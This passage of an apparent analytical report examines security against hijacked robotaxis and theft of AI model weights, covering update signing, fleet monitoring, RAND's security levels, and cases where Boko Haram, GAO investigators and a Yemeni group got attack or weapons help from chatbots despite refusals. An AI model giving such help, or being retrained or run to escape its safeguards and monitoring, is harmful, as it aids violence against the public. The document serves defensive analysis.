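If the thief uses the update system, the second computer looks for its identifier in the Director's signed instructions, finds no instruction to install this image, and stops the update. Encryption may also block the thief if the maker encrypted the image for the first computer alone. Uptane requires each computer to have its own identity key but allows several to share a decryption key, so only some fleets have this protection. UniSUF is stricter and makes a separate update file for each vehicle.

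The thief could also open the car and write the image directly into the computer's storage. Uptane does not cover this kind of physical tampering. Secure boot would probably start the image because it is genuine, but would refuse an altered copy. An old version with a known flaw might also start, unless the chip keeps its own record of the lowest version it may accept. The computer's next report would list software that the Director had not sent, and the company could investigate.

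Moving the whole computer from one taxi to the other would also attract attention, because the second taxi would start signing its reports with an unfamiliar key, which the Director may treat as an attack. But mechanics routinely replace computers, so carmakers need a way to register the new ones. Uptane suggests that a small carmaker could let authorised mechanics phone or email the details to its support staff. A thief might register a stolen computer this way by impersonating a mechanic, so the staff need a reliable way to confirm who is contacting them.

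A computer that the group has built for its own van has none of these checks. The group cannot use an encrypted copy of the image without the key, but if the copy is readable, only engineering obstacles remain, such as different sensors and missing maps.

If the thief had also stolen the Director's online keys, they could sign an instruction that names the second taxi's computer. The unaltered image would match the description in the Image repository, so the computer would install it if the hardware type was right and the release number was no lower than the current one. The taxi would then be running genuine software, perhaps in a combination that does not work properly. The computer would still reject an altered image, because it would not match that description.

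If the thief also had enough of the Image repository's offline keys, an altered image could pass the update checks. Secure boot could still block that image from starting, but only if the maker uses a separate key for secure boot and the thief does not have it.

To recover, the maker first uses the Root role to revoke the stolen keys by publishing a new list of trusted keys that omits them. It signs the list with the required number of both old and new Root keys. Once the second taxi accepts this list, it rejects anything signed with a stolen key. If the thief had reached the Image repository, the maker also restores the repository from an offline backup.

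Uptane recommends updating the cars by hand after a serious leak, possibly at a dealership, because a computer that the thief controls might falsely report that it has accepted the new keys. The small computers that check only one file have no secure way to revoke a key over the air. A robotaxi company can bring 4,000 cars back to its depots fairly quickly, but a carmaker with millions of private customers may wait months for some owners to bring their cars in.

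Revocation can also fail to reach a car because the car checks for a new list of the Image repository's keys only when the Director signals that there is software to install. After a leak, the maker may therefore have to send a dummy update that changes only a version number.

Cars that are offline do not receive the new list. Most of the Director's files might expire after a day, but a thief with the Director's online keys can sign fresh ones. The thief cannot extend the old Root list, which the guide suggests could remain valid for a year. A car that has been in a garage since before the leak could therefore keep trusting the stolen keys for up to a year, unless it receives the new list first.

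Revocation restores protection only for the maker's own cars and has no effect on a readable copy in the group's van. Preparing for it also costs money, and the deployment guide warns that this may tempt some companies to skip proper key replacement.

### Limiting what a hijacked car can do

The car needs its own limits in case an intruder gets past these controls or sends harmful commands with a stolen staff login. Waymo keeps the driving controls separate from the wireless links and encrypts traffic between its cars and its operations centres. At a Senate hearing, Waymo's witness, Peña, said, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely," according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. Senator Markey saw "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities" in the company's use of remote staff.

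Peña's statement may be accurate about steering, but the separation cannot be complete, because the driving computer has to receive destinations, advice from remote staff and software updates. Each of these needs its own checks. Waymo's two onboard computers normally share the work, and either can take over if the other develops a fault, Fox News reported. This backup would not help if both had installed the same altered software, since both would presumably behave in the same harmful way.

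A speed limit can greatly reduce the harm from a false command, because the energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed. At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car forward, a car has 1/225 of the energy it would have at 30 mph. The limit has to be in the car itself, since an intruder who controls the server could raise a limit set there.

Area limits keep a machine out of certain places or confine it to others. *Fully Autonomous Vehicle-Borne Improvised Explosive Devices* (Knopf, 2019), a master's thesis by a California Highway Patrol lieutenant, makes them its first recommendation. They would be useful against a paying customer as well as a hijacker, because the car would not drive to a forbidden place no matter who gave the command. But many people often want to go to the streets that are important enough to forbid.

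An attacker can also spoof a machine's location. Fake civilian satellite navigation signals are common enough that Uptane advises against using GPS even to tell the time. Beyerer and Müller-Quade suggest comparing several sensors, or unlocking some functions only when the machine recognises its surroundings. A robotaxi that matches its camera and lidar data against a detailed map already does something similar, so it should be harder to spoof than a drone that relies on GPS alone. An attacker who owns a drone with open software doesn't need to spoof its location, because they can remove its location limits.

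Beyerer and Müller-Quade also propose a small set of rules that the rest of the system cannot change. In their example, the rules forbid a drone from coming within five metres of a person and make it brake if its sensors show that it is too close. In one fictional scenario, these rules save a stadium crowd. An independent body certifies the rules, and ideally a different manufacturer develops and installs them, so that a single mistake or dishonest employee is less likely to affect both the rules and the drone's ordinary software. The rules can then work despite any fault in the ordinary software, as long as they have working sensors and direct control of the brakes.

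A car could not follow the same rule, since it passes within five metres of pedestrians on almost every street. It would need a rule about people in its path, with a distance that depends on its speed. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 14 metres from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time. Applying the rule would therefore require predicting where people are going, and the more prediction the rule set includes, the harder it is to keep small and certify.

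Somebody will eventually have to correct the rules as well. Beyerer and Müller-Quade write that nobody can reprogram the drone's rule set, but elsewhere recommend that two people approve any necessary changes. The recommendation is more realistic, and it means that the rule set needs protected keys like any other software. A rule against hitting people would also not stop a car from delivering a bomb in its boot, because the car could do so without hitting anyone.

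The company can also watch for unusual behaviour across its fleet. Beyerer and Müller-Quade describe a cloud service that collects the actions of many similar machines and checks whether each action has occurred before in similar situations. The service can test suspicious actions in a simulation before responding.

The main difficulty is false alarms. If a fleet of 4,000 cars makes 80,000 trips a day and the detector wrongly flags one trip in 1,000, the staff would get 80 false alarms a day, or about 29,000 a year. With one real hijacking a year, they would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before it happened.

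Detection should work much better against an attack on many cars at once. If about four cars in the fleet look odd at any moment, 50 odd cars on one street are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos* (2026) describes a prank of this kind. Checking each order separately would probably have missed it, because one customer ordering one car to that street is normal. The article also reports that experts expect attackers to target the services around autonomous cars more often than the steering, which makes this kind of detection more useful.

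There is little public evidence of how well these limits work against a real attacker. Beyerer and Müller-Quade's proposals come from fictional scenarios and include no test results. Sabouri rates defences for four-legged robots on a standard nine-point scale of technical readiness. Protections for communications score 7 to 9, so they are in use or close to it. Most defences for the robot's perception and its human operator score 3 to 5 and remain largely experimental.

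### Who can stop a car, and where?

A remote stop lets the owner end a takeover or interrupt a dangerous trip. Knopf wanted police and other public safety agencies to be able to send instructions directly to any autonomous vehicle. Alternatively, the company can direct the car and the police can meet it, as Waymo and the police did with the teenagers in San Mateo.

Direct police access would be faster in an emergency than going through the company, but it would create many more logins for an attacker to steal. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. If even one officer at each could stop cars remotely, a single careless officer could expose every fleet in the country.

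Anyone who gains control of the remote stop can use it to block roads. The stalled robotaxis in Wuhan blocked roads by accident. A company could reduce this risk by letting one employee stop a single car but requiring two to stop many. The company would then take longer to stop the cars if someone had taken over the fleet.

A remote stop also depends on the car receiving and carrying out the command. It can fail if a thief has disconnected the antenna or an intruder has replaced the software. The maker could program cars to stop after losing contact for some time, but anyone able to jam their signals could then stop them. Waymo's cars can drive safely without a constant connection, which protects them from jamming but gives a thief more time.

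Even a command from the rightful owner can endanger people. A car should leave the fast lane or a railway crossing before it stops, so its driving software must still work. Sabouri rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots, complex for legged ones and impossible for drones, which are likely to crash. A drone whose flight software still works can hover or land, but forcing it down while it is carrying explosives over a crowd could cause the harm the attacker intended.

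Someone who builds a drone from open-source parts decides whether it has a remote stop. If it doesn't, the police have to jam the drone or bring it down.

### Checking customers and their luggage

Knopf recommended that autonomous vehicles identify their users and detect both intended and unintended cargo or occupants, to guard against customers who hire a car for a harmful purpose. The recommendations rest on thought experiments, including "Is It a Cat or a Bomb?", and Knopf considered such an attack unlikely at the time because the public could not yet buy these cars. Knopf also doubted that manufacturers would adopt the measures for the public good unless regulators required them, since a company might decide that the costs to itself outweighed the benefits.

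The San Francisco burglary showed that a credit card proves little about a customer. A company could ask for an official document and compare it with a photograph of the passenger. This would make it harder to order a car with stolen details and easier to trace the customer afterwards. It would not stop an attacker with a clean record who doesn't mind being identified, and many suicide bombers presumably wouldn't mind.

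Identity checks would reduce the privacy of ordinary customers. The company would hold copies of millions of identity documents, which are valuable to thieves, and could connect each document to a record of that person's journeys. People without documents could no longer use the service. Beyerer and Müller-Quade suggest that machines could check continuously, by face, voice or behaviour, whether the same authorised person is still using them. In a taxi, this would detect a customer who hands the ride to somebody else, but the car would have to analyse its passengers for the whole journey. Most people who order a ride for a friend or parent are also doing nothing wrong.

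Cabin cameras can show dangerous behaviour early enough for staff to intervene, but staff cannot watch thousands of cars at once. Software in the car could analyse the images and send only the suspicious ones to a person. This would protect privacy better than a constant video feed, though it would have the same problem with false alarms as fleet monitoring.

A company can decide separately how long to keep the recordings. Keeping everything for a year might have helped solve the San Francisco burglary, but it would have given the company, the police and any successful hacker a year of video of people's private conversations and late-night journeys. A company could keep recordings for a short time by default and keep one longer only when somebody reports a crime.

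Load checks could be less intrusive, because they do not have to identify anyone. For underwater drones that maintain a harbour, Beyerer and Müller-Quade suggest sensors that detect a change in the drone's weight or casing, and regular sonar or laser scans to compare its hull with a model. This works because the drone should look and weigh the same every day. Weight checks would work less well for a taxi, because its load changes with every passenger and a bomb can weigh the same as ordinary luggage.

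A simpler rule for taxis would apply when a customer gets out and leaves something heavy behind. The car could stay parked until a person has looked at the object through the camera. This would make the simplest attack with a hired taxi much harder without collecting anything new about passengers. Most alarms would come from forgotten shopping, so the company might welcome the check as a way of returning lost property. An attacker could get around the rule by staying in the car, but would then lose the main advantage of a driverless car, which is not having to be there.

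This rule cannot work for delivery vehicles, which are designed to carry unaccompanied parcels. Their operators would have to check the sender or inspect the load, as some parcel companies and airlines do. Brad Templeton's 2015 objection applies to all these checks, because they make driverless vehicles slower or more expensive to use.

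## What changes when the stolen system is a general-purpose AI model?

A stolen general-purpose model would be much easier to reuse than stolen driving software. The model behind a chatbot takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs no matching sensors, calibration or maps, and the same files work on any suitable computer. But it would probably add less to what the thief could already do, because almost anyone with a bank card can use a leading chatbot within minutes, while nobody can buy access to Waymo's planner for a private van. The value of stealing a model therefore depends on how much the maker's control would otherwise hinder the thief, and on how good the free downloadable models are.

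### What the thief gets

A chatbot's maker runs the model on its own servers, so customers send requests and receive answers but never receive the model itself. This gives the maker several chances to prevent misuse. It can train the model to refuse some requests, run separate programs called classifiers that look for dangerous ones, keep records for its investigators to search, and close an account at any time.

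Anyone who runs stolen weights on their own computers avoids the developer's classifiers, usage records and account controls. The model still refuses some requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described the result as a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model.

The thief also avoids the cost of training, which RAND said was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND named only two things a thief would still need: the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). That comes to about $7 for a million words. RAND's own conversion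 gives roughly the same price for a single word as for a thousand, which is evidently an error.

Half a cent is a fair price for a company that keeps many servers busy, but a group would first have to get the servers. The best models take up terabytes, and the chips that run them have to hold the weights in memory. If each chip had room for 100 gigabytes, a one-terabyte model would need at least ten of them, along with power, cooling and somebody to set them up. A profitable criminal business or an armed group that governs territory could afford this. A small cell would more likely rent the chips from a cloud company, which would have the cell's payment details and could cut off its access. Compressed versions of a model need less hardware but usually perform somewhat worse.

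The group would need far fewer specialists to run the model than to adapt a robotaxi's software. Programs for running language models are free and well documented, so one or two competent engineers might be enough.

Stolen weights also become outdated, because the thief doesn't receive the new versions that the maker releases to its customers. AI is improving so quickly that after a year, a group's stolen model might be worse than the one it could have had by subscription.

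### RAND's five levels

The same RAND report introduced the usual way of describing how well a company protects its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from opportunistic criminals to leading states carrying out their highest-priority operations. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

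RAND listed an attack vector if it had evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened without leaving public evidence. The feasibility scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND used all this to define five security levels, matched to the five classes of attacker.

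Level 3 matters most for stopping terrorists and criminals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same five-level scale to know-how and describes level 3 as meaningful protection against insiders and organised cybercrime. A terrorist group is unlikely to be better at hacking than the best criminal gangs, so a company that has really reached level 3 should stop it. Levels 1 and 2 are basic good practice. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states and may be impossible without government help, because they involve measures such as shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

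A company that stops at level 3 could still lose its weights to a terrorist group indirectly, if a state steals them and then passes them on or fails to protect its copy.

AI may also be making some attackers more capable. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a lone political hacker and several criminals who each used AI to do much of the work of attacking many victims. Each of these campaigns would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier. If these cases are typical, a group that RAND would have put in one of the lower classes of attacker in 2024 may now belong in a higher one, and level 3 has to keep out more people than its designers expected.

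The large size of model weights helps the defender, because a company can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which gives the company a reasonable chance of noticing. RAND recommends interfaces that let employees use the model without reading the weight files, since most employees have no need to read them.

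Know-how is much harder to protect, because a researcher can give away a new training method in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for it, and their experts considered approaches through people highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The know-how is very valuable to a rival company or a state. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the price of computing stayed the same, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $10 million two years later. But few terrorist groups have $10 million to spend on training a model, so the finished weights would be far more useful to them than the know-how.

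### What companies promise, and what has leaked

In 2024, RAND thought that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels, but those levels fall short of the one designed to protect against organised criminals. Their report gives companies a way to assess their own security and leaves the assessment to them.

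Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, commit the companies to stronger safety measures, including security, for models capable of more harm. Outsiders have trouble checking whether the companies keep these commitments, because describing the defences in detail would help attackers. RAND accepted that companies have good reasons to keep such details private, and offered its security levels as a common way for them to at least state how strong an attacker they are prepared for.

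RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be contained. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in capability. The count is a minimum, since a thief who wanted to use a model secretly would not post it online. It also covers only the period up to RAND's report.

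Criminals have also stolen access to models without taking the weights. Anthropic describes data thieves it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for extortion. In several break-ins, they stole API keys, the passwords that victims' software used to reach an AI model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the model stayed on its maker's servers, the maker could still watch what they did and cut them off. A stolen key mainly lets a criminal use a model under the victim's name, with the use charged to the victim.

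Distillation is another way to copy some of a model's ability without taking its weights. The copier sends the model many questions and trains a new model on the answers, much as Waymo trains its small "student" models on the output of large ones. Anthropic treats unauthorised distillation as a form of misuse, and one case involved its most advanced models. Distillation requires the staff and hardware of an AI company, so terrorists are unlikely to do it themselves. They might still benefit if a company released a distilled copy with weaker safeguards than the original.

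In one case in Anthropic's report, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude throughout a hacking campaign against Ukrainian and European targets. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from one target and spent several days working out how the system was built. It learned the product's design, parts and suppliers, as well as details of a model that the maker had not yet announced. The spies had plenty of support, but Anthropic's account does not show them running the vision system on a drone of their own.

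### Boko Haram's subscriptions

Armed groups already get help from AI models through ordinary accounts. Users got past some of the models' safeguards in the two cases below and in a test by US government investigators. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had said in 2025 that such safeguards need constant monitoring and repair.

The most detailed account concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria whose two main factions include Islamic State West Africa Province. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. The former members said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group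 Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

They described using AI for advice at most stages of an operation. Fighters asked it to identify captured weapons and help fix them, to improve their explosives and tactics, and to explain why an attack had failed. One man recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. ADF Magazine reports that when the army dug trenches around its bases, commanders asked AI how to get over them.

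How the factions organised their use of AI may matter more than any single answer they received. Foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, brought laptops to the camps and trained selected commanders. One session had between 30 and 50 participants. Each faction then set up a special unit to manage its paid accounts, and ordinary fighters had to send their questions to it. AI companies therefore have fewer accounts to find, but closing one does little harm to a unit that subscribes to several services and has friends abroad who can open more.

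All of this rests on what former members remember and chose to tell. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a Nigerian newspaper's review of the 93-page study, notes that the study contains no records from the AI companies and no forensic evidence. Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several of the claims or determine whether AI made the group measurably more effective. Interviewing people twice on average is a good way to test whether their stories are consistent, but 27 is still a small number of witnesses. After losing 60 of 200 men, the group might also have decided to send fewer next time without a chatbot's advice.

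The main finding is still fairly credible. The two factions are rivals and were trained through different contacts, yet former members of both described specialist units and similar uses. ADF Magazine writes that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who would have been in a position to know. But they were last involved with the group in 2024, so they can say little about the models and safeguards of late 2026.

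Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said the interviews supported his research. He thinks AI mostly improves what such groups already do and is less likely to lead to new kinds of attack, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Juelich is more worried. In a passage that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted, she agrees that the known cases have not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks, but argues that small gains can add up to new abilities. For example, former members told her that AI played an important part in their learning to arm drones.

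Nothing in these accounts suggests that Boko Haram wanted any model's weights. One former member told Juelich that they had received answers to everything they asked. He was probably exaggerating, since others remembered refusals, but people this satisfied with a subscription have little reason to attempt a difficult theft.

### Four chatbots and no comparison group

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested whether they could get similar help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which they chose because many people use them. They did not tell the companies about the test, and randomly assigned two of the systems to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. Each provided usable information within 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO checked the results through research, site visits and consultations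 with experts, and called the plans "largely viable". It published its report on 18 November.

The plans contained mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one proposed a date when the supposed event was not taking place, and others had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The investigators put the plans together themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not always make clear which parts had come from ChatGPT.

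Anthropic raised a more serious objection, asking whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. This advantage, called uplift, is how much more a group can do with a technology than without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the chatbot with people who don't. Suppose 60 percent of teams with a chatbot produced a viable plan. If 50 percent of teams with only a search engine did too, the uplift would be 10 percentage points, and if only 5 percent did, it would be 55. GAO's result is consistent with either figure. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

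The investigators also ran only four tests. If their true chance of success with each chatbot had been as low as 47 percent, they would still have succeeded with all four about one time in 20. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the number of trials was too small for statistical significance. The tests are strong evidence that determined people could get dangerous help from these products in spring 2026, but they tell us little about how often that would happen.

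Some of the companies say they have since fixed much of this. OpenAI repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. That is encouraging, but it is an easier test than the original, because real attackers would try something else once a request stopped working.

The companies' reactions to the testing are the result most relevant to theft. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as saying that the products "are not fully in the control" of the companies that run them. Stealing a model lets the thief avoid the maker's monitoring, which is less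 of an advantage when the monitoring catches little. Companies that improve their safeguards should therefore expect theft to become more attractive, and should improve their security at the same time.

### A rocket in northern Yemen

A weapons project in Yemen gives the best idea of what theft would add. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a group in northern Yemen had been using the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, to work on three missile programmes. According to The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026), the group used the assistant in place of software engineers to write the guidance and control software that keeps a rocket on course. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code, while people assigned the tasks.

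Juelich and most news reports attribute the project to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* notes that Anthropic did not name the group. The attribution is based on the location and the kind of weapons, and it is very plausible because few other organisations in northern Yemen could be developing a ballistic missile.

Claude refused many of the requests. The group still test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no sign that the group ever had a working guided weapon. It banned the accounts and passed information to governments and other companies. But by then the group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so it kept some of what it had gained.

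With stolen weights, the group could also have kept using the model to diagnose failed tests for as long as it liked, and nobody at Anthropic would have seen the work, stopped it or warned a government. This matters most for a long project with many rounds of testing, which the developer of a hosted model would have more time to notice. Someone who needs only one answer may get it from a hosted model before any investigator looks.

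Like the Houthis' drone attacks, the project is poor evidence of what a small cell could do. The Houthis have an estimated 350,000 fighters and state support, and software is only one part of a rocket. Zee News counts four weapons cases described by Anthropic, while The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it could choose only from those it had detected.

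### Are the free models good enough?

Many people argue that nobody needs to steal a model, because open-weight models already offer most of what a thief would gain. Users can run them in private and retrain them, and nobody can withdraw them. The best are only some months behind the leading private models. Subrahmanian expects terrorist groups to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools. RAND wrote that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any value.

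The value of stealing a model is how much more a group could do with it than with ordinary AI accounts or the best open-weight model, whichever is more capable. News reports about AI and terrorism often compare having a stolen model with having no AI, which makes theft look more valuable than it is.

The gap between *S* and *O* varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared several Claude models with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In two of the tests, the models had to work out where somebody had taken a photograph or where the writer of some social media posts lived. In others, they wrote software to guide a small simulated drone to a vehicle.

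| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph (typical error) | 37 km | 385 km |
| Locating a writer from a week of posts (typical error) | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% of launches | 15% of launches |
| Hitting a vehicle, average of nine settings | 20% of launches | 1.6% of launches |

On the written posts, Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best Claude model, so someone who wanted to track people down this way would gain little from theft. On the drone tests, the best Claude model, Opus 5, hit the target about 12 times as often as Kimi K3 and also beat the more tightly restricted Mythos models. A group that wanted this kind of help would therefore gain most by stealing a model from a family that Anthropic sells to ordinary customers, because theft would let the group avoid the new classifiers that Anthropic has introduced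 to block such work.

These results come from simulations. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models are better than open-weight models, because it competes with their makers. None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. Anthropic notes that materials and manufacturing equipment still limit what a group can build, whatever software it has.

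The argument about open-weight models holds up well for the uses that Boko Haram's former members described. The advice they praised came from models available by 2024 or 2025. Open-weight models have since surpassed those, so a group could now download a better model than the ones that impressed Boko Haram's commanders. Better protection of private weights would not prevent this.

The argument fails for a model that its maker withholds because of what it can do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. A group that wanted such a model could not subscribe to it or download an equally capable one.

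The "some months" by which open-weight models lag are also very important here because defenders need that time to make repairs. As an invented example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, defenders repair 150 a month, and an open-weight model catches up after six months. A thief who takes the private model on the first day can choose from all 1,000 flaws, while attackers who wait for the open-weight model will find 100 left.

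Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do such harmful work. Some of those safeguards presumably run on Anthropic's servers, so they would not stop a thief who had a copy of the weights. The most likely thieves are states and criminals who already make money from hacking, since both could use such a model immediately. A terrorist group would be more likely to get the model after someone else had stolen it and posted it online.

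## How do security analysts assess a misuse scenario?

Analysts assess a possible misuse of an AI system in four main ways. They can write scenarios, ask experts to rank threats, score how difficult an attack would be, or multiply estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence. None of these methods gives a reliable probability that terrorists will attack with a driverless car, because there are no known attacks of this kind to base an estimate on. The methods are more useful for finding weaknesses, comparing controls and showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

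### Bombs in Rotterdam harbour

The 2022 white paper by Beyerer and Müller-Quade, from two working groups of the German AI expert platform Plattform Lernende Systeme, relies on scenarios. The analyst first asks what needs protection, which attacks are conceivable, and which countermeasures are possible, appropriate and permissible.

A table in the white paper lists the motives and targets of five types of perpetrator: state bodies, terrorists, competitors, criminals, and organisations that misuse their own AI, for example to monitor employees. Terrorists may want to motivate supporters, publicise their movement, spread fear, remove opponents or provoke a reaction. Their likely targets include crowds and important events. Most of the known thieves of driving software were moving to rival companies, so they count as competitors. Analysts may be more likely to anticipate such thieves if they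 consider who would want the software as well as who could copy it.

The analyst then considers three things to protect: the AI system itself, including its hardware, software and data; its mission, or assigned task; and its environment, including the people nearby. An intruder who sends a robotaxi to the wrong destination attacks its mission but may leave its driving software intact.

In three of the paper's seven scenarios, terrorists or hackers turn vehicles or drones against people or property. Each of these scenarios has a worst case and a best case. In one, terrorists tamper with a businesswoman's driverless car through its wireless link to other vehicles and road equipment. In the worst case, the car drives into a crowd on the way home. In the best case, the car's defences work, or she switches it to a safe state by hand, and nobody is hurt. Switching by hand requires somebody in the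 car, so it would not work in an empty robotaxi.

The harbour scenario is set in Rotterdam, where a swarm of underwater drones monitors the depth of the water. Militants briefly stop several drones, attach explosives with timers and release the drones to continue monitoring. In the worst case, the bombs explode two months later, damage the harbour and sink a ship in one of the main channels. In the best case, the operator finds the bombs by scanning the drones' hulls.

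In the stadium scenario, hackers plant malware in the control centre for the drones that monitor a football World Cup final. Shortly after half-time, the malware corrupts the drones' altitude reference. In the worst case, all the drones descend into the spectators. In the best case, the separate safety rules described earlier make them brake.

The harbour scenario is probably the most instructive because the militants never touch the drones' software, so encryption, code signing and strong passwords would be useless against them. An engineer who thought only about hacking could easily have missed this attack, and writing the story leads directly to a practical control.

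Scenarios are a poor guide to probability. Beyerer and Müller-Quade say that theirs are neither complete nor representative. They recommend giving the best protection to whatever could cause the most damage, while taking the likelihood of attack into account, but they offer no way to estimate that likelihood. They also assume that the controls work in every best case.

Detail can make an unlikely story more convincing. If an attack requires five steps, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of success, the attack has about a 17 percent chance of succeeding. A reader who finds each step believable may well overestimate the attack's chances.

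The white paper noted that nobody had yet observed a terrorist organisation using AI systems. Former members of Boko Haram have since said that the group asked chatbots for advice on weapons and tactics. None of the paper's seven scenarios describes anything similar. The scenarios were meant to illustrate defences rather than to forecast misuse, but the omission shows that a set of dramatic scenarios can easily leave out a simple use.

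### Thirty-one people and a grid of squares

An expert ranking covers more threats and requires participants to compare them. In February 2019, 31 people attended a two-day workshop on AI and future crime, organised with University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including the police and defence, and seven from private companies. Most were based in Britain. They considered crime in general, including terrorism, up to 15 years ahead.

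Small groups rated each crime on four criteria. Harm covered damage to victims and society, and profit covered whatever the criminal wanted, which for a terrorist could be terror. Achievability measured how feasible the crime was. The last criterion was defeatability, but a high score meant the crime was hard to stop.

For each criterion, each group had a grid of 16 squares in seven columns, with one square in each outer column and four in the middle. The participants wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them around the grid until they agreed on the placement. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four criteria on a common scale. They then added achievability to difficulty of defeat, added harm to profit, and took the smaller of the two sums as the overall score.

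Taking the smaller sum prevents a very harmful but nearly impossible crime from ranking first. Within each sum, however, a high score can make up for a low one. Suppose a crime scores 1.5 for achievability and −0.5 for difficulty of defeat, which add up to 1.0, and 1.2 for harm and 0.3 for profit, which add up to 1.5. Its overall score is 1.0, even though the police could stop it fairly easily.

The participants rated the use of driverless vehicles as weapons as highly achievable, highly harmful and moderately profitable, but relatively easy to defeat, because barriers and traffic restrictions work whether or not a car has a driver. It was among the six most worrying of the 18 crimes, and impersonating people with fake audio or video ranked first.

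The grid ranks the 18 crimes only relative to one another, so a crime could place in the top six and still be extremely unlikely to happen. The ranking also depends on the list of candidates. The organisers prepared most of it, though the groups could add crimes of their own.

Experts also disagree about the individual ratings. Only 13 months earlier, Black had judged that overriding a driverless car's collision avoidance was beyond most individual terrorists. The workshop's organisers agreed that such attacks would need more skill than ordinary vehicle attacks, yet the participants rated them highly achievable. The organisers had too little data to analyse the differences between groups in detail, so the average may hide a lot of disagreement.

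Recent news probably affected the workshop's results. Terrorists had driven vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017, and a news story about AI-written text broke during the workshop. The organisers acknowledged that current events had shaped the discussions and that some of the concerns might prove temporary.

The workshop ranked autonomous attack drones in the middle group, below driverless vehicles. Hundreds of armed groups have since attacked with drones, and none is known to have attacked with a driverless car. This is a weak test of the ranking, because people piloted most of those drones and the workshop's 15-year period runs until 2034.

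### How carmakers score an attack

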